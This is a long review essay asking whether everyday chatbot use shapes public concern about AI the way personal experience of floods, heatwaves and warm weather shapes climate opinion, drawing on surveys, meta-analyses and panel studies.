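# Does using chatbots change concern about AI the way extreme weather changes concern about climate?

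## Experience, belief and concern in the two cases

Researchers who study risk perception, or how people judge dangers, often ask whether living through a hazard makes people take it more seriously. Since the mid-2000s, many researchers have asked this about climate change. They compare the views on global warming of people who have been through floods, heatwaves or unusually warm days with the views of people who have not. Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019) reviewed 73 such papers in *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect.

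The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. Chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer requests in ordinary language, have let people try advanced AI that they had previously only heard about. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% said they used chatbots, including 24% who said they did so daily. In 2024, 33% reported using them, in response to a slightly different question. In 2023, only 18% of adults had tried ChatGPT, and they were probably an unusual group. A sample like Pew's now includes roughly 1,200 daily users and 2,600 people who don't use chatbots, which is enough for researchers to test whether use changes minds.

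### The argument from climate to AI

The reason to expect chatbots to raise concern comes from climate research, and the argument has four steps:

1. People worry less about a hazard they have not met.
2. Meeting the hazard supplies what was missing.
3. Using a chatbot is a way of meeting AI risk.
4. So using chatbots should raise concern about AI.

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) held that people come to feel at risk in two ways. The more effective is personal exposure to bad consequences, usually repeated. The other is thinking through a statistical summary from experts. This works less well because it is mostly fear or worry that gets people to take precautions, and figures about a distant future rarely frighten anyone. Most Americans at the time knew global warming only through descriptions. Weber expected people to learn extremely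 effectively from growing personal evidence, though possibly too late.

The first step rests on the idea of psychological distance, meaning how far away from oneself a thing feels. The psychologists Trope and Liberman developed it as part of a theory that people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. A thing can be distant in place, in time, socially (it happens to other people) or in the sense that it may not happen at all. The idea is popular, but the evidence for it is patchy. Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022) reviewed 84 studies in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* and found that efforts to make climate change feel closer sometimes increased people's support for action, sometimes decreased it and sometimes had no effect. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) examined polls in *The psychological distance of climate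 change is overestimated* and found that most people already see climate change as happening now and close by. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments in which people used an AI co-writing tool to imagine distant policy risks reaching them personally. The risks felt closer than after reading an expert's text, by a little over a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread), but the effect on attitudes was less dependable, so a risk can come to feel near without people changing their view of it.

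People who study polls already make a version of this argument about AI. In a discussion of a June 2026 poll, Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine *The Argument*, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical as long as voters do not see AI's impact in their own lives, but that opinion can move fast once it becomes real (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). They had a crisis in mind, though, and Weber's stronger route also goes through *adverse* consequences. Someone whose house floods has been harmed, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has only used the technology, and it is not obvious that this counts as experiencing the risk. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step.

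The second step also depends on how people explain the event. Weber notes that even a serious hurricane will raise alarm about global warming only if the public connects the two. This connection is usually called attribution, a person's judgment that a larger process, such as climate change, caused or worsened an event.

### Why use might lower concern instead

The rival expectation is normalization, in which people see a technology as less risky because it has become familiar and they have noticed no harm from it. Weber's article supports this too. Daily exposure to a risk makes it seem less risky, which is how Weber explains why technical experts rate nuclear power as much less dangerous than the public does.

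A card experiment that Weber describes shows one way this could happen. People chose between two decks. In one, every card paid $9. In the other, nine cards in ten paid $10 and the tenth paid nothing, so the average was also $9. Among people who saw the odds in a pie chart, 72% took the sure $9, compared with 24% of those who learned the odds by drawing cards for as long as they liked. People who learn from experience give extra weight to recent outcomes, and a rare bad outcome has usually not happened recently. Weber compares parents, who read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination, with doctors, who remember thousands of vaccinations without incident and worry less.

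A regular chatbot user is in much the same position as the doctor. Hundreds of uneventful sessions should make AI feel safe, whether or not it is. The doctor's memories are at least a sample of the relevant risk, but it is much less clear that today's chatbot sessions are a sample of what might go wrong with more powerful systems. When a rare event does occur, people who learn from experience give it more weight than its probability warrants, so someone who has felt safe for two years might quickly change their mind.

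Usefulness could have a similar effect. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a pattern, common to many technologies, in which people who see larger benefits tend to see smaller risks. In Pew's survey, 30% of all adults (most chatbot users) said chatbots help their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. If seeing benefits lowers perceived risk, a helpful session could reduce concern without teaching the user anything about danger. But the pattern is a correlation, and people who were never worried may be more likely to notice benefits.

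### What counts as experience

Direct experience here means encountering a hazard or technology oneself, rather than hearing or reading about it. Hearing about a risk can also change people's views substantially, even without direct experience of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% among the audience of a talk at Harvard. People who already knew the subject changed their views least. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, so the size of the shift may not generalize to other people.

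Ordinary use means routine chatbot use in which nothing alarming happens. The term excludes sessions in which the chatbot fails badly or does something the user thought impossible, because users may learn something quite different from them.

Researchers study experience through measured exposure or self-reports. Measured exposure is a record independent of the respondent, such as temperatures from a weather station or a log of someone's AI use. Self-reported experience is whatever respondents say they have lived through or used. In climate research, Gärtner and Schoen (2021) note, measured weather tends to have small and short-lived effects compared with self-reported experience. One reason is that people's reports of their experience already depend on the beliefs those reports might seem to explain. In *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a joint survey by research centres at Yale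 and George Mason University, 46% of Americans agreed that they had personally experienced the effects of global warming. A person who thinks global warming is a hoax can hardly agree, however hot the summer was.

Asking people whether they use ChatGPT is a cleaner measure of experience, since they don't need a theory of AI to answer. It still misses some exposure. When Pew asked about the AI summaries that appear above search results, 10% were not sure whether they had ever read one. A question such as "has AI harmed you?" would again depend on attribution, because people would have to judge whether AI caused the harm.

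### Belief, concern, policy and behaviour

Opinion about a risk has several parts, which may not change together. Kenny, Geese and colleagues (2024) sorted the questions from more than 315 questionnaires in *A framework for classifying climate change questions used in public opinion surveys*, and treated belief, worry and support for policy as separate categories. Belief means thinking that a risk is real and has a given cause or probability. Concern means worrying about the risk or rating it as serious. Kenny and colleagues write that believing in climate change is necessary but not sufficient for worrying about it.

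In the Yale and George Mason survey, 68% of Americans believed global warming is happening and 66% were at least somewhat worried about it, though only 29% were very worried. The politics and policy volume of *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) reports that 77% of registered voters supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. Over the previous year, 10% had contacted officials to urge action.

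For AI, the corresponding numbers come from different polls, so they are not directly comparable. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% believed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate it. Only 27% had never used AI tools. At least about half of all adults, then, have used AI tools and are concerned about AI, so use does not eliminate concern.

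Jain's poll also shows how easily a headline can blur these distinctions. Just 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. Those voters may still care about AI, because a question about top issues measures how it ranks against prices or health care, and a person can be quite frightened of something that ranks fourth.

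### Three kinds of AI risk

Climate surveys regularly find that people expect more harm to others than to themselves. For example, 58% of Americans think global warming will harm people in the United States, while 45% think it will harm them personally. Polling on AI and work shows a similar gap. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of people with jobs were concerned that AI might make their own obsolete. The 70% figure is a forecast about the economy, so it belongs with worries about harm to society, such as misinformation, schooling or privacy, rather than with fear for one's own job. Pew found that 40% of adults expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expect a negative effect on themselves.

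Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that US voters and AI experts both rate existential risks, such as the collapse of civilization, as much less likely than economic or ethical risks but much larger in impact, so the ranking of these risks would reverse depending on whether a survey asked about likelihood or severity. Concern is distinct from both judgments. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that a technology (not necessarily AI) will end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation.

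A plumber may feel secure in their job, expect AI to do great damage to schools and elections, and consider human extinction from AI far-fetched. A programmer with good savings may put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten but not worry much about losing their job. Averaging either person's answers into a single "AI concern" score would hide most of what they think.

It could also hide a real effect of use, because one kind of worry may displace another. Weber describes an experiment in which Argentine farmers received an unfavourable seasonal climate forecast. They became more worried about the climate but less worried about politics, although nothing political had changed. If worries about AI displace one another in the same way, a user who becomes anxious about work might become less anxious about extinction, and their total worry would barely change.

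### How researchers look for an effect

The simplest design is a one-time survey that compares people who have had an experience with people who have not. It is cheap and can be very large. Its main weakness is selection, because people who choose to use AI may already have held different views from people who do not. For example, in Pew's data 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, against 28% of those 50 and over. Adults under 30 are also the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, with 48% expecting it to be negative, compared with 37% of people 50 and over. A researcher who ignored age could therefore find that users are more worried than non-users even if using chatbots had changed no one's mind. Optimists are probably quicker to try new tools, which would bias the comparison the other way.

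A one-time survey also can't show whether learning about AI makes people more concerned or concerned people read more about it. In Quinnipiac's survey, 50% of people who said they know a great deal about AI were very concerned, against 31% of those who said they know hardly anything. Concern has grown as use has spread. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to mean fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026. But much else happened in those two years, so the trend doesn't help much in showing whether use affects concern.

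In a panel study, researchers question the same people more than once to see whether a person's concern changes after they start using a chatbot. Because each person is compared with their earlier self, traits that stay fixed, such as upbringing or an anxious temperament, can't explain the change. But it could still come from something else that happened at the same time, such as their employer announcing layoffs in the month they first used ChatGPT.

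In a natural experiment, something outside people's control determines who gets the experience. Climate researchers have an advantage here because people's opinions don't affect whether they get a warm week. The survey itself can still introduce selection, though. One of the papers in the review by Howe and colleagues found that wealthier people were overrepresented among respondents in warmer weather. For AI, the nearest equivalent of a warm week would be an employer giving a chatbot to one office months before another, for reasons unrelated to what the staff think of it.

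A randomized experiment goes further by letting chance decide who has the experience. If the group is large enough, people who have it and people who don't will be alike on average in everything else, including their earlier views. Climate researchers cannot assign floods at random, so they have used substitutes such as game-like simulations of extreme events. *The Role of Personal Experience and Prior Beliefs* (Sambrook, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2021) describes both experiments and studies that follow people over time as scarce. AI researchers can hand out chatbot accounts at random for very little money. However, they can mostly assign only ordinary use for an hour or a few weeks, and a person who uses a chatbot every day for years may learn something different from it.

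## What floods, heatwaves and warm days do to climate concern

Climate researchers have used all of these designs to study the effects of weather, except experiments that randomly assign people to it. They mostly find that unusual weather makes people slightly more concerned for a few weeks, though some careful studies find no effect.

Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers that compared a measure of weather or extreme events with a measure of climate opinion, and called the evidence mixed. The papers were published between 2006 and early 2019. To find them, the reviewers went through the first 25 pages of some 16,000 Google Scholar results. In 32 of the papers, researchers asked people what they had experienced. In 51, they used an outside record such as weather station data, and ten papers did both.

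In 27 of the 32 papers that used self-reports, people who said they had experienced unusual weather or its effects also tended to believe in climate change more or worry about it more. Results varied much more among the papers that used outside records. Several found more belief or concern after a warm day, week or month, while others found no effect over similar periods. The largest recent US study, with 348,500 survey responses from 1999 to 2017, found slightly more worry when a state's average temperature for the year was higher. Several other papers on long-term temperatures found little or no effect, as did most of the few that followed opinion over time. Rainfall had little or no link with climate opinion. Most British studies of floods did find a link, but residents of Boulder, Colorado, felt more vulnerable after a flood and did not change their beliefs about climate change.

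It is hard to tell which of these papers contradict each other, because they measure different things. A "warm" period can mean hot in absolute terms or hot for the season, and it can last a day or ten years. Researchers often measure drought with indices that climatologists and farmers use, which may not match what a resident notices. Some survey questions ask about belief and others about concern. One long-running US survey combines several attitudes in a single answer, such as that climate change is a serious problem and needs immediate action, so a change in responses could reflect a change in belief, concern or support for policy. Of the 73 papers, 52 cover only the United States.

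These studies also have statistical problems. Everyone in a city gets the same heatwave, so surveying a thousand people there reveals much less about the effect of heatwaves than surveying a thousand people who each had different weather. Most of the papers don't account for this, which makes chance results look stronger than they are. Weather can also correlate with party support, as when the middle of the United States is cold and the coasts are hot. And researchers can try yesterday's temperature, last week's and last summer's until one of them predicts opinion. Better designs compare responses from the same county in a warm week and a normal one, but only a handful of the papers do anything like this.

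Still, Howe and colleagues argue in their review that if unusual weather affected opinion as strongly as party affiliation does in the United States, researchers would probably have noticed by now.

### The average effect

One meta-analysis covered only "local warming", the tendency of people to take climate change more seriously when it is warm where they are. It pooled 31 observations from 17 papers, with 82,952 people in total, and estimated that a 1°C rise in temperature increases worry about climate change by 1.2%. The effect was larger for temperatures over longer periods, and smaller for behaviour than for beliefs.

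The 1.2% has no stated base, so it could mean a few different things. If the effect is linear, a heatwave 3°C above normal would raise worry by 3.6%. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 66% of Americans were at least somewhat worried. That share would rise to just under 70% if the 3.6% means percentage points, or to a little over 68% if it means 3.6% of the existing level. Surveys often record worry as a score, and for someone who averages 3 on a four-point scale, 3.6% is about a tenth of a point. On any of these readings, nearly everyone would give the same answer during the heatwave as in an ordinary week.

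In *A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change*, Xia, Ye and colleagues (2022) included floods, droughts, storms and other events as well as temperature. They combined 302 results from 70 articles, covering 351,378 people, and found an average correlation of 0.098 between experience and climate opinion (95% confidence interval 0.061 to 0.135), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Experience therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's views. If one person with the experience and one without it were picked at random, the person with the experience would be more concerned roughly 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if experience and concern were unrelated.

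Even this estimate may be too high. Simpler statistical models gave correlations between 0.054 and 0.063. The results were also lopsided in a way that suggests publication bias, meaning that journals print studies that find an effect more readily than studies that don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as 0.098 in a similar test on chatbots, a researcher would need about 400 people in each group. Detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many.

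Sorting the results by type of event produces some surprises:

| Type of event | Results pooled | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| General hazard experience | 20 | 0.153 |
| Unusual temperatures | 97 | 0.10 |
| Drought | 39 | 0.044 |
| Flood | 22 | 0.036 |
| Heatwave | 16 | not clearly above zero |
| Cyclone | 22 | not clearly above zero |
| Rain or snowfall | 39 | not clearly above zero |
| Wildfire | 2 | not clearly above zero |

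Xia and colleagues find a smaller effect for floods than for warm weather, though one would expect a flood to frighten people more. The largest effect is for the vaguest category, which includes questions about "personal experience with climate change". Only people who already believe in climate change are likely to say yes to those. The bottom rows don't prove that wildfires or heatwaves have no effect, and there are only two results on wildfire, which is far too few to tell.

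Xia and colleagues convert the earlier analysis's result to a correlation of 0.085, close to their own 0.10 for unusual temperatures (second row). The two analyses probably include some of the same studies, so their estimates are not fully independent.

### Warm weeks

In *Local Warming*, Li, Johnson and Zaval (2011) asked residents of the United States and Australia for their opinions about global warming and whether the day was warmer or cooler than usual. Those who thought the day was warmer were more concerned and gave more money to a global-warming charity. The researchers explain this by attribute substitution, in which people replace a hard question (is the planet heating up?) with an easier one (is it hot today?). The only paper in Howe and colleagues' review to use laboratory experiments found that warmth increased belief in climate change and that thirst increased belief in the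 risk of desertification. Thirst is not evidence about deserts, so people in these studies were probably not learning about the climate. Such an effect should disappear when the weather changes.

Egan and Mullin (2012), in *Turning Personal Experience into Political Attitudes*, tested this nationally. They distrusted self-reports, so they took five Pew surveys from 2006 to 2008 and used each respondent's zip code to look up how far the past week's temperature had been from normal for that place and time of year. Pew asked whether there is solid evidence that the earth has been getting warmer over the past few decades, which measures belief rather than concern.

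On average, 73% said yes. *Local weather patterns affect beliefs about global warming, researchers find* (2012), a summary from New York University, reports that people became one percentage point more likely to agree for every 3°F (1.7°C) the temperature was above normal. At that rate, a week 3°C above normal would raise agreement from 73% to about 75%. The Journalist's Resource, which also summarizes the study, reports that temperature mattered more than age, race or education. It mattered most to people with a moderate interest in politics.

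Cold weeks lowered belief by about as much as warm weeks raised it, so the two effects should roughly cancel out over a year of ordinary weather. If a place stayed 1°C above normal for months, the estimate implies a lasting gain of only 0.6 of a percentage point, even assuming people do not get used to the warmth.

Long hot spells had a larger effect. Egan and Mullin studied people who had been through a heatwave in the past three weeks, lasting at least seven days with temperatures 10°F (5.6°C) or more above normal. These people were 5.0 to 5.9 points more likely to believe the earth was warming than people who had as many hot days but no heatwave. Hot days in a row therefore seem to affect belief more than the same number spread out. But people interviewed 12 or more days after a heatwave were no different from people who had not had one.

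### Floods

A flood does lasting damage, so it might change minds for longer. The best-known study is *Perceptions of climate change and willingness to save energy related to flood experience* (Spence, Poortinga and colleagues, 2011). Interviewers visited 1,822 people across Great Britain between January and March 2010 and asked whether they had recently personally experienced flooding in their local area, and 363 said yes.

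Those 363 averaged 3.03 on a four-point scale of concern about climate change, and the people who said no averaged 2.90. The difference is about 0.14 standard deviations, twice the average that Xia and colleagues found for floods but still small. The gap was wider on some other questions. People who reported flooding were less uncertain that climate change was happening (2.27 against 2.56 on a five-point scale) and more likely to think it would affect their area (3.63 against 3.25). They also felt more able to do something about it. They were only slightly more willing to cut their energy use greatly (3.65 against 3.57).

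Spence and colleagues argue that flooding affects willingness to save energy indirectly, by making people more concerned and more confident that their actions matter. Their statistics fit that account, but they measured everything in a single interview and acknowledge that they had to assume the direction of influence. People who already worry about the climate may be more likely to count a waterlogged high street as a flood they experienced, which the question's wording allows. One in five respondents said they had experienced flooding, which would be around ten million adults, whereas Spence and colleagues put the number of people affected by the recent floods in the hundreds of thousands. Most of the 363 who said yes had probably seen a flood nearby without getting water in the house.

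The study also cannot show how long the difference lasted, since "recently" could mean last week or three years ago. An earlier British survey, from 2003, found almost no difference in climate views between people who had experienced flooding and people who had not. Spence and colleagues suggest that later floods and growing attention to climate change explain why their result was different.

A panel study that used official records found much less encouraging results. *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change* (Visconti and Young, 2024) followed Americans who answered the same question in 2010, 2012 and 2014. It used federal disaster declarations to identify respondents whose counties had a flood, hurricane, severe storm or fire in the year before each survey. It then compared changes in their views with changes among people whose counties had no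 disaster.

Floods, hurricanes and severe storms had no detectable effect on agreement that climate change is a problem that needs action. Fires raised agreement by 0.08 on a five-point scale, but the effect was gone by the next measurement. The confidence interval for fires ran from 0.002 to 0.155, barely excluding zero. With four kinds of disaster and two points in time, one such result could easily occur by chance.

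The long gap between disaster and survey doesn't seem to explain this. An effect that lasted two weeks would have vanished before the survey, but Visconti and Young's main conclusions held when they used disasters from the same year as the survey instead. They had chosen the longer gap because they expected people to deal with their own living conditions first and think about the climate later.

### Why self-reported experience gives larger effects

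Spence and colleagues asked people about floods and found a difference, while Visconti and Young used official flood records and found none. The two studies differ in country and question, so comparing them doesn't settle much, but the same gap appears across the literature. In Xia and colleagues' analysis, using self-reports raised a study's result by about 0.125 with other features of the study held constant, which is more than the average effect of 0.098.

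Some studies include both people's own reports of extreme weather and independent measures of their exposure. In one US paper in the review by Howe and colleagues, climate opinion was related to people's own reports of some kinds of event, but not to official records of hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts. In another, which covered four communities hit by tornadoes or wildfires, how much harm people said they had suffered predicted their views, but how close they lived to the damage did not.

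This is partly because people's reports depend on what they already believe. Asking about experience and opinion in the same interview makes this worse, because people like their answers to be consistent. Self-reports are still useful. Residents of Oklahoma could tell quite well whether a season had been unusually warm or wet, although their politics influenced their answers. Climate views also seem to affect reports of rain and floods less than reports of temperature, perhaps because the term "global warming" mentions only temperature.

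Measured exposure tends to understate a real effect, while self-reported experience tends to overstate it. A disaster declaration covers a whole county, including people who stayed dry. Suppose a flood reaches one resident in five and raises those residents' concern by half a point. Average concern across the county then rises by only a tenth of a point, which a survey could easily miss. A weather station can also be many miles from the people whose weather it is supposed to record. The true effect is probably between the measured and self-reported estimates, though nearer the measured one for temperature, since everyone in a town gets roughly the same warm week.

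The evidence conflicts on whether effects are largest among people who had definitely suffered, as they should be if vague records were the whole problem. In a Norwegian survey that Sambrook and colleagues describe, people who had suffered damage from an event such as a flood or landslide were 40% more likely to be concerned about climate change. But Xia and colleagues found smaller effects in studies of people directly exposed to disasters than in other studies. They suggest that victims may protect themselves from distress by not thinking about the cause. That explanation is speculative, and the finding itself is uncertain because only about 3% of the people in their data had been directly exposed.

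### Differences between people and between countries

The largest recent study of self-reported experience, *Climate hazard experience linked to increased climate risk perception worldwide* (Dablander, 2025), used a 2023 poll of 128,093 people in 142 countries. Respondents said whether they had experienced hazards such as floods, heatwaves or wildfires in the past five years, and whether they saw climate change as a very serious threat.

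For all eleven types of hazard, people who had experienced the hazard were more likely than others in their country to see climate change as a very serious threat. The difference for heatwaves was about as large as the difference between people with and without a university education. The differences varied a lot from country to country for droughts, heatwaves and floods, and much less for hurricanes, landslides and wildfires. The link between experience and concern did not clearly vary with a measure of how well a person could cope with disasters.

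This relationship disappeared when countries were compared by the share of people who had experienced hazards and the share who saw a serious threat. According to the University of Amsterdam, where Dablander works, more than four in ten people in Oceania had experienced a hazard, compared with two in ten in Europe. It also reports that nearly three quarters of South Americans saw climate change as a very serious threat, compared with about half of Europeans.

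A modest effect on individuals would produce both findings, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that experiencing a hazard makes a person 5 percentage points more likely to see climate change as a very serious threat. If 40% of people in one country and 20% in another have had the experience, the share who hold that view should be about 1 point higher in the first country. That would be too small to notice among 25-point differences that come from politics, news coverage and other differences between countries.

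Another possible explanation is that worried people are more likely to say they have lived through a heatwave. Reported experience and concern would then be correlated within each country even if heatwaves had no effect on concern. Dablander's data can't rule this out, because the hazards are self-reported. The same is true of *Global Public Concerns about Climate Change*, which used the 2021 round of the same poll in 121 countries. It found more concern among people who said severe weather had harmed them, and also among people who knew someone else it had harmed.

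*Experience and Self-Interest* (2026) reports that extreme heat and disasters make people see more risk. It combines measured location data on these events with surveys of 148,712 people in 137 countries, and also follows 9,500 Americans over time. The measured data make the effect harder to dismiss altogether. The paper argues that the response depends on self-interest, so people in places that stand to lose more from climate change become more concerned and more supportive of policies against it.

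### Following the same people for years

Nearly all of this evidence concerns a single event or a short period, but one strange summer may affect people differently from ten. Sansone (2026), in *Come Rain or Shine*, can examine both short and repeated exposure because the UK Household Longitudinal Study surveyed the same people about the environment in 2012–2014 and again in 2018–2020.

Sansone compared each day's temperature with the local average for that month over the previous 30 years, and picked out the most unusual days. On one such day in May 2012, South Harris in Scotland reached 25.6°C instead of its usual 11.7°C. Interviews took place all year round, so it was close to random whether someone was interviewed just after a hot spell. The outcome was an index of ten statements that mixes belief with concern. One statement is about whether people's own behaviour contributes to climate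 change, and another is about whether the environmental crisis has been exaggerated.

People interviewed within 30 days of extreme heat scored about 1.7 points higher on a 100-point version of the index, where the average was 54. This result was barely statistically significant. Less extreme heat had no effect, and neither did cold. As in Egan and Mullin's study, heat that lasted several days had a larger effect. The effect was strongest in the first two weeks and indistinguishable from zero after a month.

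Over six years, the association reversed. Environmental belief and concern rose by about 5 points on average, but rose less among people who had been through more unusually warm spells. For each extra warm spell, the gain was about 0.13 points smaller. The quarter of people with the most warm spells gained about 2 points less than similar people who had none.

Sansone explains this by motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence in whatever way is most comfortable. The item that changed most was about whether the crisis has been exaggerated. The slowdown looked stronger among people who were already very concerned and among homeowners, who have property to lose, but neither difference was statistically reliable. The homeowner result is also hard to reconcile with *Experience and Self-Interest*, in which having more to lose makes people respond with more concern.

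A simpler possibility is that people get used to warm spells. This matters for the comparison with chatbots, because a daily user is more like someone who has experienced many warm spells than someone interviewed the week after a heatwave. Another possibility is that people enjoy the warmth. Sansone tested this by separating summer from the rest of the year and found that the slowdown came from warm spells outside summer. That rules out enjoyment of hot summers as the explanation, but people may also enjoy mild days in winter.

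I would not lean on the long-run result too heavily.

Before statistical adjustment, people who experienced no warm spells gained 5.4 points and those who experienced the most gained 5.3. The slowdown appears only after Sansone controls for where people live and other differences between them. The Brexit referendum also took place during these years, and Sansone acknowledges that political changes may have affected some areas more than others.

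Behaviour and opinion did not change together. The survey asked how often people did things like switching off lights in empty rooms, using public transport or taking fewer flights. Extreme heat raised belief and concern for a few weeks but did not change these habits. Extreme cold lowered the behaviour score by 4 to 5% without changing what people thought about the climate. Some of that drop is probably practical, since few people want to cycle or turn down the heating in a cold snap. Over six years, the number of warm spells made no significant difference to behaviour either.

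These are still only people's own accounts of their habits. Howe and colleagues found no study that had measured actual changes in behaviour, but a recent experiment comes closer. In *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* (Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues, 2026), 1,451 Americans chose between options that paid them different bonuses and caused different amounts of real carbon emissions. Each figure stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record how long each person looked at the bonuses and at the emissions.

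County records showed that 48% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats had lived through at least one extreme weather event in the month before the study. Yet Democrats had about twice the odds of choosing the option that was better for the climate, and recorded extreme weather did not widen or narrow that gap. People who blamed extreme weather on climate change spent relatively more time looking at the carbon figures, but people who had recently been through it did not.

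## Attribution, prior beliefs and news as links between weather and concern

Suppose a flood ruins the ground floors of two neighbouring houses. One owner decides that climate change is making such floods more common, and becomes much more worried about it. The other blames the council for allowing houses on a flood plain, and worries about the climate no more than before. A survey that averages the two will find only a modest effect. The small average effects found in climate research could hide many differences like this, so researchers have tried to find out why the same event changes some people's concern but not others'.

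### Blaming climate change for the weather

Neighbours who experience the same extreme weather can differ in whether they attribute it to climate change. In *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) used a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries to study how strongly attribution relates to support for climate policy, rather than to concern. People rated five policies, ranging in popularity from protecting forests and land (82% supported this very much) to taxing carbon-intensive foods such as beef (22%).

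The researchers estimated people's exposure to extreme weather with a computer model instead of asking them what weather they had lived through. The model divides each country into squares about 4.5 km wide and estimates how many people live in squares that a hazard has hit. This gave the share of each country's population exposed to each of seven hazards in an average year over recent decades. Everyone in a country gets the same score, so an American who lives beside a burning forest has the same wildfire score as one who lives in Manhattan.

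Each respondent rated how much climate change had increased the impact of floods, heatwaves, heavy storms, wildfires, heavy rain and droughts in their own country over the last decades, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The average attribution rating was 3.8.

The more people blamed climate change for extreme weather, the more they supported climate policy. For five of the seven hazards, people in more exposed countries were no more supportive than people in less exposed countries. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in countries more exposed to heavy rain. Cologna and colleagues suggest that wildfires may be different because they leave visible destruction and their smoke makes people worry about their health. Visconti and Young also found an effect for fires but not for other disasters. However, the wildfire and heavy-rain results both disappeared when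 Cologna and colleagues accounted for each country's size and how widely its people believed in climate change.

The contrast between exposure and attribution is also less striking than it looks. The analysis covered about 47,000 people with their own attribution scores, but they lived in only 65 countries, so there were only 65 exposure scores for each hazard. In a simple comparison of 65 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be distinguishable from zero, which is more than twice the average correlation Xia and colleagues found between experience and climate opinion. For heatwaves and heavy rain, nearly everyone in the sample counted as exposed, which leaves little variation to study. Exposure could have a real but modest effect that this design would miss.

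Like self-reported experience, the attribution result may partly reflect what people already believed. The survey did not ask whether people believed in climate change, so the researchers could not compare believers who blame climate change for the weather with believers who do not. Cologna and colleagues acknowledge that supporting climate policy could also make people quicker to attribute a storm to climate change.

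If attributing extreme weather to climate change turns experience into support for climate policy, exposure should matter most among people who make that attribution. This was true of heatwaves and tropical cyclones. The pattern was reversed for droughts, floods and wildfires. Greater exposure went with more support among people who saw little role for climate change, while people who saw a large role supported the policies strongly regardless of their country's exposure.

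Howe (2021), in *Extreme weather experience and climate change opinion*, describes a British study in which people who reported being flooded saw more risk from climate change only if they attributed the flood to it. This is consistent with attribution being necessary for a flood to raise concern, but people who already feared climate change were probably more inclined to blame it for the flood.

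Some kinds of weather are easier to blame on climate change than others. A researcher's summary on Skeptical Science, a climate science website, describes a comparison of 11 measures of temperature, rain and snow with Americans' answers about whether they had experienced global warming. Only hot, dry days made people more likely to say they had. But people can notice heat without changing their minds about its cause. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* used a survey of 1,605 people. Those who had been through more record-breaking hot days were more likely to rate the daytime heat of 2022 as worse than in earlier years, but no more likely to believe in climate change.

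### Prior beliefs

When people who are sure of global warming also report more experience of it, there are two possible explanations, experiential learning and motivated reasoning. In experiential learning, someone who was unsure becomes more certain after a strange summer. In motivated reasoning, someone who is already certain sees global warming in a summer that a doubter would call ordinary.

Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2013), in *The relationship between personal experience and belief*, surveyed a representative sample of Americans in 2008 and the same people again in 2011. They examined whether people who reported experiencing global warming in 2008 grew more certain of it by 2011, and whether people who were certain of it in 2008 became more likely to report experiencing it.

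Myers and colleagues found both experiential learning, mainly among people who were not very engaged with the issue, and motivated reasoning, mainly among people who were highly engaged. They put about 75% of American adults in the less engaged group, so on their account most people could still learn from the weather. However, people who report experiencing *global warming* have already attributed what they experienced to it, so the study cannot show that weather alone starts this learning.

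Official records offer a check on what people report. Lyons, Hasell and Stroud, in *Enduring Extremes*, asked 3,057 Americans which extreme events they had experienced in the past five years and compared the answers with weather service data for the places where they lived. The University of Exeter's summary, *Experiencing extreme weather is not enough to convince climate chance sceptics* (2018), gives these figures:

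| Event in the past five years | Said they had experienced it | Lived in a county with one on record |
|---|---|---|
| Drought | 41.0% | 4.4% |
| Flood | 29.3% | 21.3% |
| Tornado | 19.8% | 25.3% |
| Hurricane | 16.7% | 4.3% |

About nine times as many people reported a drought as lived in a county with one on record. Some of the gap arises because people travel and move house, and because a gardener may call a dry spell a drought long before the weather service does. But the reports also varied with politics. People who favoured liberal news sources reported drought more often than the records would suggest. They were also more likely to say they had experienced a polar vortex, the popular name for the bursts of Arctic air that reached the United States in 2014 and 2015, while Republicans were less likely to say so. In the Northeast, where the cold was worst, party and media made no difference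 to what people reported. Political loyalty seems to affect reports most when people can reasonably disagree about what happened.

Lyons and colleagues found no link between climate beliefs and experience of tornadoes, hurricanes or floods. They did find one for droughts and polar vortexes, but whether people reported experiencing those events varied with their politics. Because these reports were the least reliable, the correlation is hard to interpret as evidence that people learned from the weather.

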